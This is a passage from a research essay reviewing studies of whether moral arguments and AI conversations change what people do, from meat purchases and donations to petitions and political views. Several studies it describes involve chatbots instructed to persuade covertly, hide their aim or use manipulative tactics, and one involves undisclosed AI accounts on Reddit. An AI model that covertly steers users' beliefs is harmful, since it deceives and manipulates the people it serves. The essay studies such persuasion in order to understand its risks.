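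Over three years, students who had heard the lecture chose meat 5.6 percentage points less often than the control group. The effect was 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. Some of this growth came from students graduating and leaving the sample. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the effects were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points, which is closer to steady than growing. The effect did not fade in either case, whereas the effect of the AI conversations on policy opinions had shrunk to a seventh of its original size after ten months.

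However, the lecture spent about 25 minutes on meat's contribution to climate change and about 20 on its effects on health, and made no moral argument about animals. It also urged students to eat less meat and gave them a list of plant-based meals in the dining halls. Climate change is a moral issue too, but a student could have cut down purely for her health. The meal records also don't measure whether students still believed what the lecturer had said. A student who found that she liked a plant-based meal could have kept ordering it for three years after forgetting the lecturer's arguments.

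If people form this kind of habit, they can keep behaving differently after they stop holding the belief that first changed their behavior. In that case, a researcher who finds that people still eat less meat can't infer that they still hold the view, just as she can't infer from a changed rating that they changed their diet.

The results also call for caution because the researchers randomly assigned whole classes, only ten in all, so a chance difference between a few classes could look like an effect of the lecture. The students who heard the lecture were also eating less meat before it, with meat in 59% of their meals against 66% for the other students. However, that gap widened after the lecture, whereas regression to the mean would have narrowed it.

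Accounts of the team's earlier report on the first year also conflict. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that meat purchases drifted back to roughly their old level by the end of the year, while The Vegan Society's research briefing *Eating to Save the Planet* describes an effect that weakened but remained significant throughout. The effects were larger in the second and third years, so a lasting return to old habits is unlikely.

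### The wider record on meat

All three of these experiments took place at colleges in southern California. A broader analysis, *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025), combined 41 randomized studies with about 87,000 participants. It included only studies that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. Studies also needed at least 25 people in each group or, if researchers assigned whole classes or sites, at least ten classes or sites. The analysis includes Jalil and colleagues' lecture but not the two Riverside experiments.

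The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.12. If half of all meals contain meat, that is a drop of about 3.5 percentage points. Appeals to animal welfare had a smaller effect of 0.03, which was not significantly different from zero. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. When Green and colleagues corrected for this, the overall average fell to 0.01.

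On the same scale, the drop in larger purchases in the first Riverside experiment is about 0.13. That is well above the average but not unusual, since Green and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of true effects exceed 0.1. The Riverside students also had 50 minutes in which they could raise objections and hear replies, whereas over half of the 112 estimates come from leaflets, articles and similar educational materials, whose average effect was 0.01.

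The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two experts to evaluate the meta-analysis, and both were critical. In *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, Matthew Jané (2025) praised the open data and code but objected to the exclusion of small studies, the amount of guesswork in calculating effects, the use of a single outcome from each study, and the lack of a serious assessment of bias. He also criticized Green and colleagues for entering an effect as 0.01 when a paper reported only that it was not significant, which treats an unknown effect as if it were known to be close to zero.

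*Can we do useful meta-analysis?* (David Reinstein, 2025) summarizes the dispute for The Unjournal. Both reviewers faulted the search for studies, which relied heavily on earlier reviews. Green replied that the literature contains tens of thousands of papers, too many to sift by keyword, and that strict requirements for including studies were the team's main protection against bias. Reinstein finds this partly reasonable but wants a clearer distinction between evidence that the effects are small and a lack of good evidence about their size.

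The criticisms make the 0.07 estimate less precise, and the treatment of missing results could have made it too low. But the criticisms give little reason to think the true average is large. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that narrowly failed their requirements, the average rose to 0.20, as one would expect if weaker methods exaggerate effects.

Recent experiments on single meals show why those requirements matter. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025) gave people a café voucher after they watched a video. Among those who watched a video about the environmental harms of animal farming, 73% spent the voucher on a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29% of those who watched one about renewable energy. The difference is large, but only 39 people took part, and each chose a single sandwich. In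 the team's larger experiment, 102 students chose a menu for a formal dinner. About 20% of those who watched a video on animal farming chose the plant-based meal, while nobody in the control group did. Neither result shows what people ate the next day, when some may have eaten extra meat to compensate.

### Arguments for giving money away

Charity offers a cleaner test of argument because researchers can give people money and measure how much they donate. Matthew Lindauer and colleagues (2020) did this in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*. They used Singer's argument that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should also be willing to give up a similar amount to save a child far away. They added that the distant child moves us less because human feelings evolved when people could help only those nearby, so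 the weaker feeling is no evidence that the distant child matters less.

Both the argument and a photograph of a single child in need raised donations. Their effects did not differ significantly, although on Haidt's account the photograph should have had a much larger effect. Combining the appeals did not work significantly better than using only one.

In earlier experiments by Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May, a story about a child helped by donations tended to increase giving, but philosophical arguments alone had little or no effect. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman therefore held a contest for an argument that would increase donations. Participants who read an entry had a one-in-ten chance of winning a $10 bonus, and decided how much of it they would donate before learning whether they had won. Those who read the winning entry, by Lindauer and Singer, chose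 to donate $3.98 on average, compared with $2.58 in the control group.

According to the winning entry, $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. The suffering of a child in a poor country surely matters more than a thousandth as much, so it is good to give the $25. Readers can check the arithmetic in this argument, but it also makes them imagine their own child going blind. The contest can't show whether the reasoning or the image led people to donate. The best of several entries also tends to have benefited from luck, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller than $1.40.

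Giving away part of a bonus that one will probably never receive is also a very easy way to be generous. The Riverside control group had read an article in which Singer asks for much more, arguing that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries while that money could save a life. Afterward, they were 0.25 standard deviations less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the article may have backfired, or that students may have learned from it to count restaurant meals as luxuries, which would have made the promise harder. Lindauer's donors and these students faced related arguments, but the donors could comply on the spot without changing how they lived.

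### Why ethicists behave like everyone else

If moral arguments improve conduct, people who study them for a living should behave unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this by surveying American professors. In their results, published in 2014, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at the previous evening's meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields. The differences in what they reported eating were not statistically significant.

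Their other studies found similar results for giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with one's mother and stealing library books. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries in 2019, ethicists again behaved no better on most measures. The exception was meat, as ethicists there condemned it more and reported eating less of it.

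The most familiar explanation is weakness of will: an ethicist sincerely thinks eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway. This fits the findings on meat well enough, but it fits those on emails and library books badly, because doing the right thing there takes little self-denial and ethicists still did no better.

Another explanation is that people who are good at arguing may also be good at rationalizing, which would cancel the benefits of philosophical skill. But the most convenient excuse for eating meat would be to decide that it is fine, and ethicists reject that view more often than anyone else in the survey. If they rationalize, they must be excusing individual meals, by telling themselves that the animal is already dead or that one dinner changes nothing.

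In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019), Schwitzgebel suggests that most people try to be about as morally good as the people around them, rather than good by an absolute standard. On this view, an ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong concludes that she and her colleagues are all somewhat worse than she had thought, and keeps eating meat as they do.

This would explain how the same argument could change students but not professors. The students discussed it in a group and could see classmates taking it seriously, so their idea of normal behavior may have changed along with their opinion. There are hints of this in the 2019 discussions, where the share of students pledging to avoid meat ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

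But if people mainly follow their peers, telling them that others are eating less meat should work much better than giving them reasons. In Green and colleagues' meta-analysis, interventions using social norms and other psychological techniques had an average effect size of 0.10, hardly more than the 0.07 for persuasion. A cafeteria sign may influence people less than a friend eating with them, so this result counts only against a strong version of the idea.

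The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has proposed that any change philosophy was going to make in professors' conduct happened when they were undergraduates. If so, ethicists should eat noticeably less meat than professors who never studied the arguments, but the American survey found no clear sign that they do.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every student Rachels's argument and varying only what they learn about their classmates' reactions. If moral mediocrity is the main obstacle, students who hear that most of the class has cut down on meat should buy less of it than students who hear that nobody has, even if both groups find the argument equally convincing. Maria, who heard her argument alone, would then be in much the same position as the ethicist, because her opinion changed but the people around her didn't.

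## Testing whether AI conversations change what people do

Schwitzgebel and colleagues checked philosophy students' restaurant receipts, but nobody seems to have done the same for people who argued with a chatbot about meat. Experiments on whether AI changes behavior have mostly measured acts that people can finish on a screen in a minute or two, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus. These acts are much easier than changing one's diet, but unlike a rating, they require participants to give something up.

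### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. They randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs. Most then chatted for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth, the control group, chatted about something neutral, such as recycling.

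To sign the petition, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, the persuasive chat raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. It also led people to give the organization an extra 4.9% of their study bonus, or about 8p. Participants could raise more money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The chat added 2.3 clicks on average, but this effect was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. In the second experiment, which had 9,950 people and used four models, two of them newer, the chat raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

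A real signature is better evidence of conduct than a stated intention, but people may still sign to please. The AI had urged them to sign only moments earlier, in a study that was paying them. A signature given to oblige a chatbot still counts for the campaign, but it is weak evidence of what the signer believes. The control group spent those seven minutes on another subject, so some of the effect may come from simply thinking about the petition rather than from the AI's arguments.

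### Changing minds without collecting signatures

If the AI gets people to sign a petition by changing their minds, the versions that change minds most should also collect the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues could check this because they randomly varied the AI, using 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across the 15 combinations and 0.18 across the eight strategies. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

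A fairly strong relationship could exist despite these low correlations. The correlation of 0.05 comes from only 15 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.55. The interval for 0.18, which comes from eight points, runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Chance error in each estimated effect also pulls the correlations toward zero.

The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, an AI told to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for an AI given instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. But the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, supplying facts was again among the best ways to raise support, but it raised signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing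 by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of increasingly firm commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI free to combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

Similarly, the versions of the AI that people said taught them more changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but they did not collect more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

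One likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Support for the petitions rose mainly among people who hadn't supported them beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from those who had. For example, a chat might get a woman who has long thought narrow crates cruel to sows, but never acted on it, to sign without changing her opinion. A man who had never thought about pigs might learn how farms keep them and move from 3 to 4 on the seven-point scale, but not sign. The study would record effects on both attitudes and action, although neither person changed their mind and then acted on it. The researchers examined this split only in exploratory analyses, but they checked that it wasn't just a result of supporters already being near the top of the scale.

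Facts therefore seem to affect people's opinions more than whether they sign petitions, at least straight after a conversation. On average these chats changed both, but the chatbot that moves Maria's rating furthest isn't necessarily the one most likely to change her dinners.

### Other subjects, other gaps

The gap between belief and action also varies with the topic. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). The comparison group read one-sided information on cards instead of having a neutral chat.

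On public policy, the AI changed more views than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but not significantly more to donate. On investments, it shifted people's choices and their willingness to stake a bonus on those choices. On health supplements, an AI told to use manipulative tactics reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they would pay for a trial or consult an adviser.

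The study's design tied the petition result to participants' beliefs. Participants saw a petition that matched their final view, and the researchers measured signing of petitions that matched the side the AI had argued for. Changing people's minds would therefore have increased these signatures even if the AI made no one more willing to sign a petition.

For *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,201 Americans who were already worried about climate change. People who talked with an AI equipped with climate data had stronger intentions to take feasible, high-impact steps than people who searched the web (by 0.22 standard deviations), but were not significantly better at ranking the steps by how much they cut emissions. They did rank the steps better than people who did neither, but this improvement did not explain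 their stronger intentions. The researchers didn't record whether anyone took the steps.

### A pound for Save the Children

The study that compared AI with debaters and canvassers on policy questions ended with an experiment on charitable giving. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

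The 2,888 participants chatted by text with the AI, with a canvasser, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity, so each percentage point in the table equals a penny per person.

| Comparison | Just after the chat | 95% confidence interval | About 4.5 months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI against control group | +21.3 points | 16.6 to 26.0 | Not detectable |
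| Canvassers against control group | +6.6 points | 1.5 to 11.6 | Not detectable |
| AI against canvassers | +14.7 points | 11.3 to 18.1 | +1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0) |

The AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did (a difference of 6.0 percentage points), and those who donated after talking to it gave about 13p more. The canvassers had to type instead of talk, so the comparison is a poor guide to how they would do on a doorstep.

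In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, gave them a new £1 bonus and let them choose again. They had not preregistered this follow-up. The interval in the last row rules out the AI having kept most of its lead, but it is consistent with an AI lead of 5p, about a third of the original, or a small lead for the canvassers.

That interval also concerns only the difference between the AI and the canvassers. If each had left people giving 4p more than the control group, that difference would be zero. Comparisons with the control group should reveal such an effect, but that group began with only 341 people. If the effect on giving faded along the curve that fits opinions on policy, about 15% of it would remain after four and a half months, or about 3p for the AI. Judging by the margins of error in the original experiment, the follow-up would have had only about a one-in-four chance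 of detecting 3p even if every participant had returned.

The study gives good evidence that most of the effect on giving disappeared, but it can't show that behavior returns to normal faster than opinions do.

### A prompted act or a faded belief

The donations could have fallen back for at least two reasons. The conversation may have prompted a single donation without changing what anyone believed. For example, someone who had always thought well of Save the Children might have given a pound after learning what it could buy, but by September nobody was prompting her and she had no new belief to act on. Or the conversation may have changed a belief only temporarily. Someone might have become convinced that it is wrong to keep money that would do far more for a sick child, given for that reason, and then lost the conviction over the summer.

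The petition experiments make the first account somewhat more plausible, because there the increase in action came mostly from people who already agreed with the cause. Participants' impressions of the donation chats don't help much in choosing between the accounts. They rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to making a plan, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

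A third possibility is that the new belief lasted but no longer led to gifts, perhaps because people felt they had already done their share. Donation records alone can't distinguish the three possibilities, because each would produce a rise in giving followed by a return to normal. The table shows how measuring belief would help.

| What happened | Belief just after | Belief months later | Giving months later |
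| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chat prompted one act | Unchanged | Unchanged | Back to normal |
| A belief changed and faded | Changed | Back to normal | Back to normal |
| A belief lasted but stopped leading to gifts | Changed | Still changed | Back to normal |

In this follow-up, participants in the donation experiment made a new decision about money, and only those in the policy experiments rated their views again. To fill in the table, researchers would need to measure both belief and behavior at every wave, in the same people and in a control group.

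The belief question would have to be a moral one, such as whether it is wrong to keep money that could protect a child's health, rather than whether participants like Save the Children. The researchers would also need to collect data again after a week and after a month, while some of the effect remains. If people give because of what they believe, giving should fade roughly as the belief does.

Asking about the belief could affect the donation, because someone who has just said that keeping the money is wrong may feel awkward about keeping it. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of the participants about their beliefs before giving them the money, and ask the other half after they have decided what to do with it.

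If the people whose beliefs changed most also gave most, that wouldn't prove that the change in belief caused the giving, since generous people may be more likely to do both. A stronger design would randomly assign people to different AI conversations. In one, the AI would argue that people have a duty to give, without asking for a donation. In another, it would ask for a donation and explain how to make it, without any moral argument. If only the moral argument changed beliefs, and its effect on giving lasted longer than the request's, that would be good evidence that the change in belief caused some of the giving.

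To detect a 3p effect reliably, such a study would need about 2,800 people in each group to return, because donations in the original experiment varied so widely.

### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have followed both moral belief and observed conduct over time after an AI conversation. *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations* (White, Allen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it reports no follow-up. Participants divided $1 between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate as highly effective, and did so again after a conversation or a written message. In the later version of the paper, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, which covers 1,949 Americans, a dialogue with an AI that argued for the foundation raised donations to it by 45.9% compared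 with a control conversation. A fixed message written by an AI raised them by 28.7%. The dialogue also shifted moral attitudes about giving. Repeating the survey and the donation task at a later date would have provided much of the missing evidence.

Other studies, such as Crabtree and colleagues' experiment on transgender rights, followed up with participants later but relied on what people said they were willing to do. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, conversations with an AI made people more willing to make sacrifices for the climate, and about 35% to 40% of the conversations' effect remained after a month.

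Researchers can observe conduct over a longer period. Andrews-Fearon (2023) registered a trial, *Charitable Giving Chatbot on Facebook*, with a plan to record both immediate and later donations using a tracking pixel, a small piece of code on a web page. Researchers could add questions about moral belief to such a design.

People report acting on AI advice when they want the help. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. These self-reports concern personal problems, so they don't measure moral persuasion. But someone who asks a chatbot how to eat less meat may well cook differently that week, though she had probably made up her mind about meat before she asked.

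## Estimating the effect of everyday AI use

In nearly all the experiments so far, a researcher chose the subject and paid people to take part in the conversation. Outside a study, people choose what to ask. Someone might use a chatbot every day for a year, for recipes, emails and a dispute with a landlord, and never ask whether it is wrong to eat pigs. If the chatbot raises the question itself, they can ignore it, close the window or switch to a different chatbot. They will also hear from friends, family and the news. Experiments with assigned conversations therefore show how far a chatbot can change the views of someone who is listening, but provide little evidence of how far chatbots change people's views in ordinary life.

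Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their first experiment, a chatbot arguing for immigrants' access to public benefits raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher did about as well. They estimated that, including the cost of getting voters' attention, chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to do on a large scale.

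Chatbots have since improved at the second step. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that newer models were more persuasive than campaign ads. But a better argument has no effect on people who never hear it, and Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

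### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The best evidence on everyday use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants. One randomly assigned group received a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic arose naturally. A second group received an unmodified chatbot. A third received the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

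Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an overtly persuasive conversation.

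The covert effect could be small because the topic rarely came up, or because the chatbot's arguments were weak when it did. If only one participant in ten ever mentioned the policy, an average shift of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who did, almost as large as the effect of the overt conversation. If everyone had discussed the policy every week, the same average would mean the covert arguments barely worked.

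There is some reason to think that covert arguments are weaker, because a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't easily present much evidence while helping someone with an unrelated task. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Telling them beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. But when researchers told the AI to persuade without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

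If the 0.36 is an immediate effect and fades as the effects of the UK political conversations did, about 0.14 would be left after a month, still four times the covert effect.

Moral questions may come up more often than an economic policy does, because many practical questions have a moral side. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how to refuse her sister a loan is also asking what she owes her sister. A chatbot that was covertly trying to persuade Maria could mention how farms keep pigs whenever she wanted a recipe, which might give it fifty chances a year. However, a user who wants a recipe may not tolerate a moral argument, and advice about a loan might never affect the user's general principles. I expect moral topics to give a chatbot more chances to persuade than Kalla's topic did, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

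### Models that nobody told to persuade

Kalla's covert chatbot was instructed to change people's minds, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested what happens without such instructions. They measured the political positions expressed by 43 models, then selected some of the most liberal and most conservative models for each of four topics (gun control, immigration, police and taxes). The 1,523 American participants either discussed a policy proposal with a model for three minutes or had no conversation, and then said whether they supported the proposal. Some models were instructed to argue for one side, and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

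Instructing the model to argue increased how often people ended up on its side by 10.6 percentage points. Models behaving naturally had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided beforehand would be meaningful.

This result is good evidence that people reach much the same views whether they spend a few minutes with a liberal-leaning model or a conservative-leaning one. It is weaker evidence that ordinary models have no influence. In 391 of the assigned chats, the participant never typed anything, which would dilute any effect. The test also compares the two sets of models with each other, so it can't detect a shift in views that both sets cause. Such a shift is possible because all the models leaned Democratic when they answered the policy questions from a large voter survey.

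To detect a shared push, researchers have to compare people who talked with a model to people who didn't. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports this comparison for spoken conversations. Even an AI that wasn't instructed to argue for a side shifted opinions relative to the control group, and it had more effect on people who had initially disagreed with it. So it would be premature to assume that models have no influence without such an instruction.

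Chatbots may have little influence on many topics because they usually don't take sides. Aldahoul and colleagues found 1,019 political conversations in a large collection of real ChatGPT chats and put the users' questions to five other models. A panel of AI judges classified 64% to 81% of each model's answers, including ChatGPT's original ones, as neutral. But the models differed most on topics including the death penalty and racial justice, where ChatGPT's answers were typically neutral and most of the other models' answers were liberal. A user's choice of chatbot might therefore matter more for moral questions than for questions about tax rates.

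The same chatbot may also give different people different answers. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026), 160 Americans asked election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. According to the title, what ChatGPT says "depends on who's asking". If personalized answers tend to agree with users' existing views, everyday use could strengthen those views without changing the average view.

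Even advice that people like may not affect what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. But with only around 140 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

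### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

People also encounter AI-written opinions when a program offers to finish their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favor one answer. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterward.

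Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People's attitudes moved toward the assistant's position by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterward reduced the shift.

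Warnings work better in conversations. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Telling some participants that a chatbot's operator can instruct it to persuade, and that it may present information selectively, reduced the change in their attitudes by 48%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.

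One explanation is that people reading a chatbot's arguments can silently argue back, whereas people writing with AI suggestions are busy composing their own case. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how suggestions draw writers' attention to particular ideas, which they then rephrase in their own voice and connect to their own experience. The ideas may then feel like their own, so a warning about the AI's bias seems irrelevant. That study wasn't designed to establish cause, and the warnings differed between experiments, so this explanation is still a guess.

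The writing experiments and Kalla's result are compatible. Everyone in the writing experiments had to write about the topic on which the assistant was biased, while Kalla's chatbot could influence people only when its topic came up. Together, the results suggest that covert influence can work when people encounter it, and that in ordinary use they may seldom encounter it on any one topic. But the writing experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased and surveyed participants right after the writing, so they don't show that an ordinary writing assistant changes anyone's views for long.

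### How repeated exposure could add up

Even a small effect could matter if it recurs every month. In a simple model, each month of AI use adds *e* points to a person's rating, and a share *r* of the accumulated change survives to the next month:

change this month = *r* × change last month + *e*

The change stops growing when the amount that fades each month equals the amount added. At that point the change is the same in both months, so

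long-run change = *e* / (1 − *r*)

The one-month follow-up of the UK political conversations suggests that *r*, the share of the effect left after a month, is about 0.4. If each month of exposure adds 5 points (*e* = 5), the total change is 5 points after the first month, 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 7 after the second and 7.8 after the third, and it levels off at 5 / 0.6 ≈ 8.3. If exposure then stops, 3.3 points remain after a month and 1.3 after two. The change would level off higher, at 11.6 points, if *r* were 0.57, the share of the effect left after five weeks in Chen and colleagues' 2025 immigration experiment.

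The model assumes that every month adds the same amount, which is doubtful because hearing an argument again may have little further effect. In the climate experiment described earlier, three messages at first persuaded people no more than one did. The model also leaves out opposing voices, except to the extent that *r* reflects them, and assumes that the rating never reaches the end of the scale.

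The assumption that matters most is that the same share of the remaining effect fades every month. The data from the ten-month follow-up of political conversations fit better if about 14% of the effect lasts and the rest shrinks each month to 30% of its size the month before. The table compares the two assumptions when *e* is 5. Under both, 40% of a single month's effect remains a month later.

| Time | Same share fades every month | 14% never fades |
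| --- | --- | --- |
| After 1 month of exposure | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| After 3 months | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| After 6 months | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| After 12 months | 8.3 | 14.5 |
| 6 months after a year's exposure ends | 0.0 | 8.4 |

If part of the effect lasts, the change keeps growing by 0.7 points a month and would reach 84 points after ten years. The growth would have to slow before then, probably because repetition becomes less effective.

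Kalla's experiment suggests that *e* is far below 5 for covert persuasion on an economic policy. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, the covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations is about 1 point. If that effect built up over the eight weeks, or roughly two months, then *e* + 0.4*e* = 1, so *e* is about 0.7. The change would level off at 1.2 points if the same share fades every month, and would reach about 2 points after a year if 14% lasts.

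These figures are rough. If the experiment's three groups were about equal in size, the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or two to three times the estimate. The figures are also averages over everyone, including people who never mentioned the policy. *e* could be several times higher for someone who discusses a moral question with a chatbot every week, and is presumably zero for someone who uses one only to fix spreadsheets.

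### Why persuasion is hard to find in the world

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, we would have noticed by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, and Republicans spent about 90% of that money. Successful AI persuasion should have helped Republicans beat their polls, but they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT have also attracted little attention. None of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

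He attributes the gap to what he calls "easy-mode persuasion". Participants in a study have agreed to pay attention and, he thinks, probably don't hold their views very strongly. Voters can ignore a message, and one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot's texts. Even if every reply had led to a 10-point shift, the average across the targeted voters would have been 0.17 points.

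Simon makes a similar case. He accepts that AI can persuade people, but argues that getting their attention is harder, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

The low response rate supports both of them. The election result is much weaker evidence. An AI-generated video ad is not a conversation, so we can learn little about chatbots from its failure. There was also no control group, and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. If the ads changed people's minds before the final polls, those polls would have included that change, so Republicans would not have beaten the polls.

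A better reply is that a campaign has to interrupt people to get their attention, while chatbot users bring their own questions. A man who asks a chatbot whether he should move his father into a nursing home is already paying attention and may not have a settled view to defend. Tadepalli doesn't deny this, since he limits his argument to political and social media persuasion. The chatbot's influence here depends mainly on whether it takes a side, which its operator can decide. The 10.6-point difference between models told to argue and models behaving naturally shows how much that decision can matter, at least right after a conversation.

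*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a future AI could influence a person, their allies, and nearly all the information that person sees. This is a prediction about more powerful systems rather than evidence about current ones. But Kalla's experiment probably couldn't measure this kind of group influence, because most participants' friends presumably weren't using the covert chatbot. If one chatbot nudged a whole circle of friends in the same direction, they might reinforce each other's new views, and less of the change would fade. If the friends used chatbots with different leanings, the chatbots' effects might partly cancel out.

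One attempt to test AI persuasion outside the laboratory mainly showed the ethical obstacles to such research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), moderators and users objected to the fabricated identities and the profiling of users without consent. Reddit banned the accounts, and the preprint was removed. Even without these problems, the study would have measured persuasion only among people who had sought out arguments.

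Ordinary chat logs avoid these artificial conditions, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that they aren't designed to show what causes what. If Maria asks a chatbot about farm animals every week and then gives up bacon, she may have had doubts about eating meat before she asked her first question.

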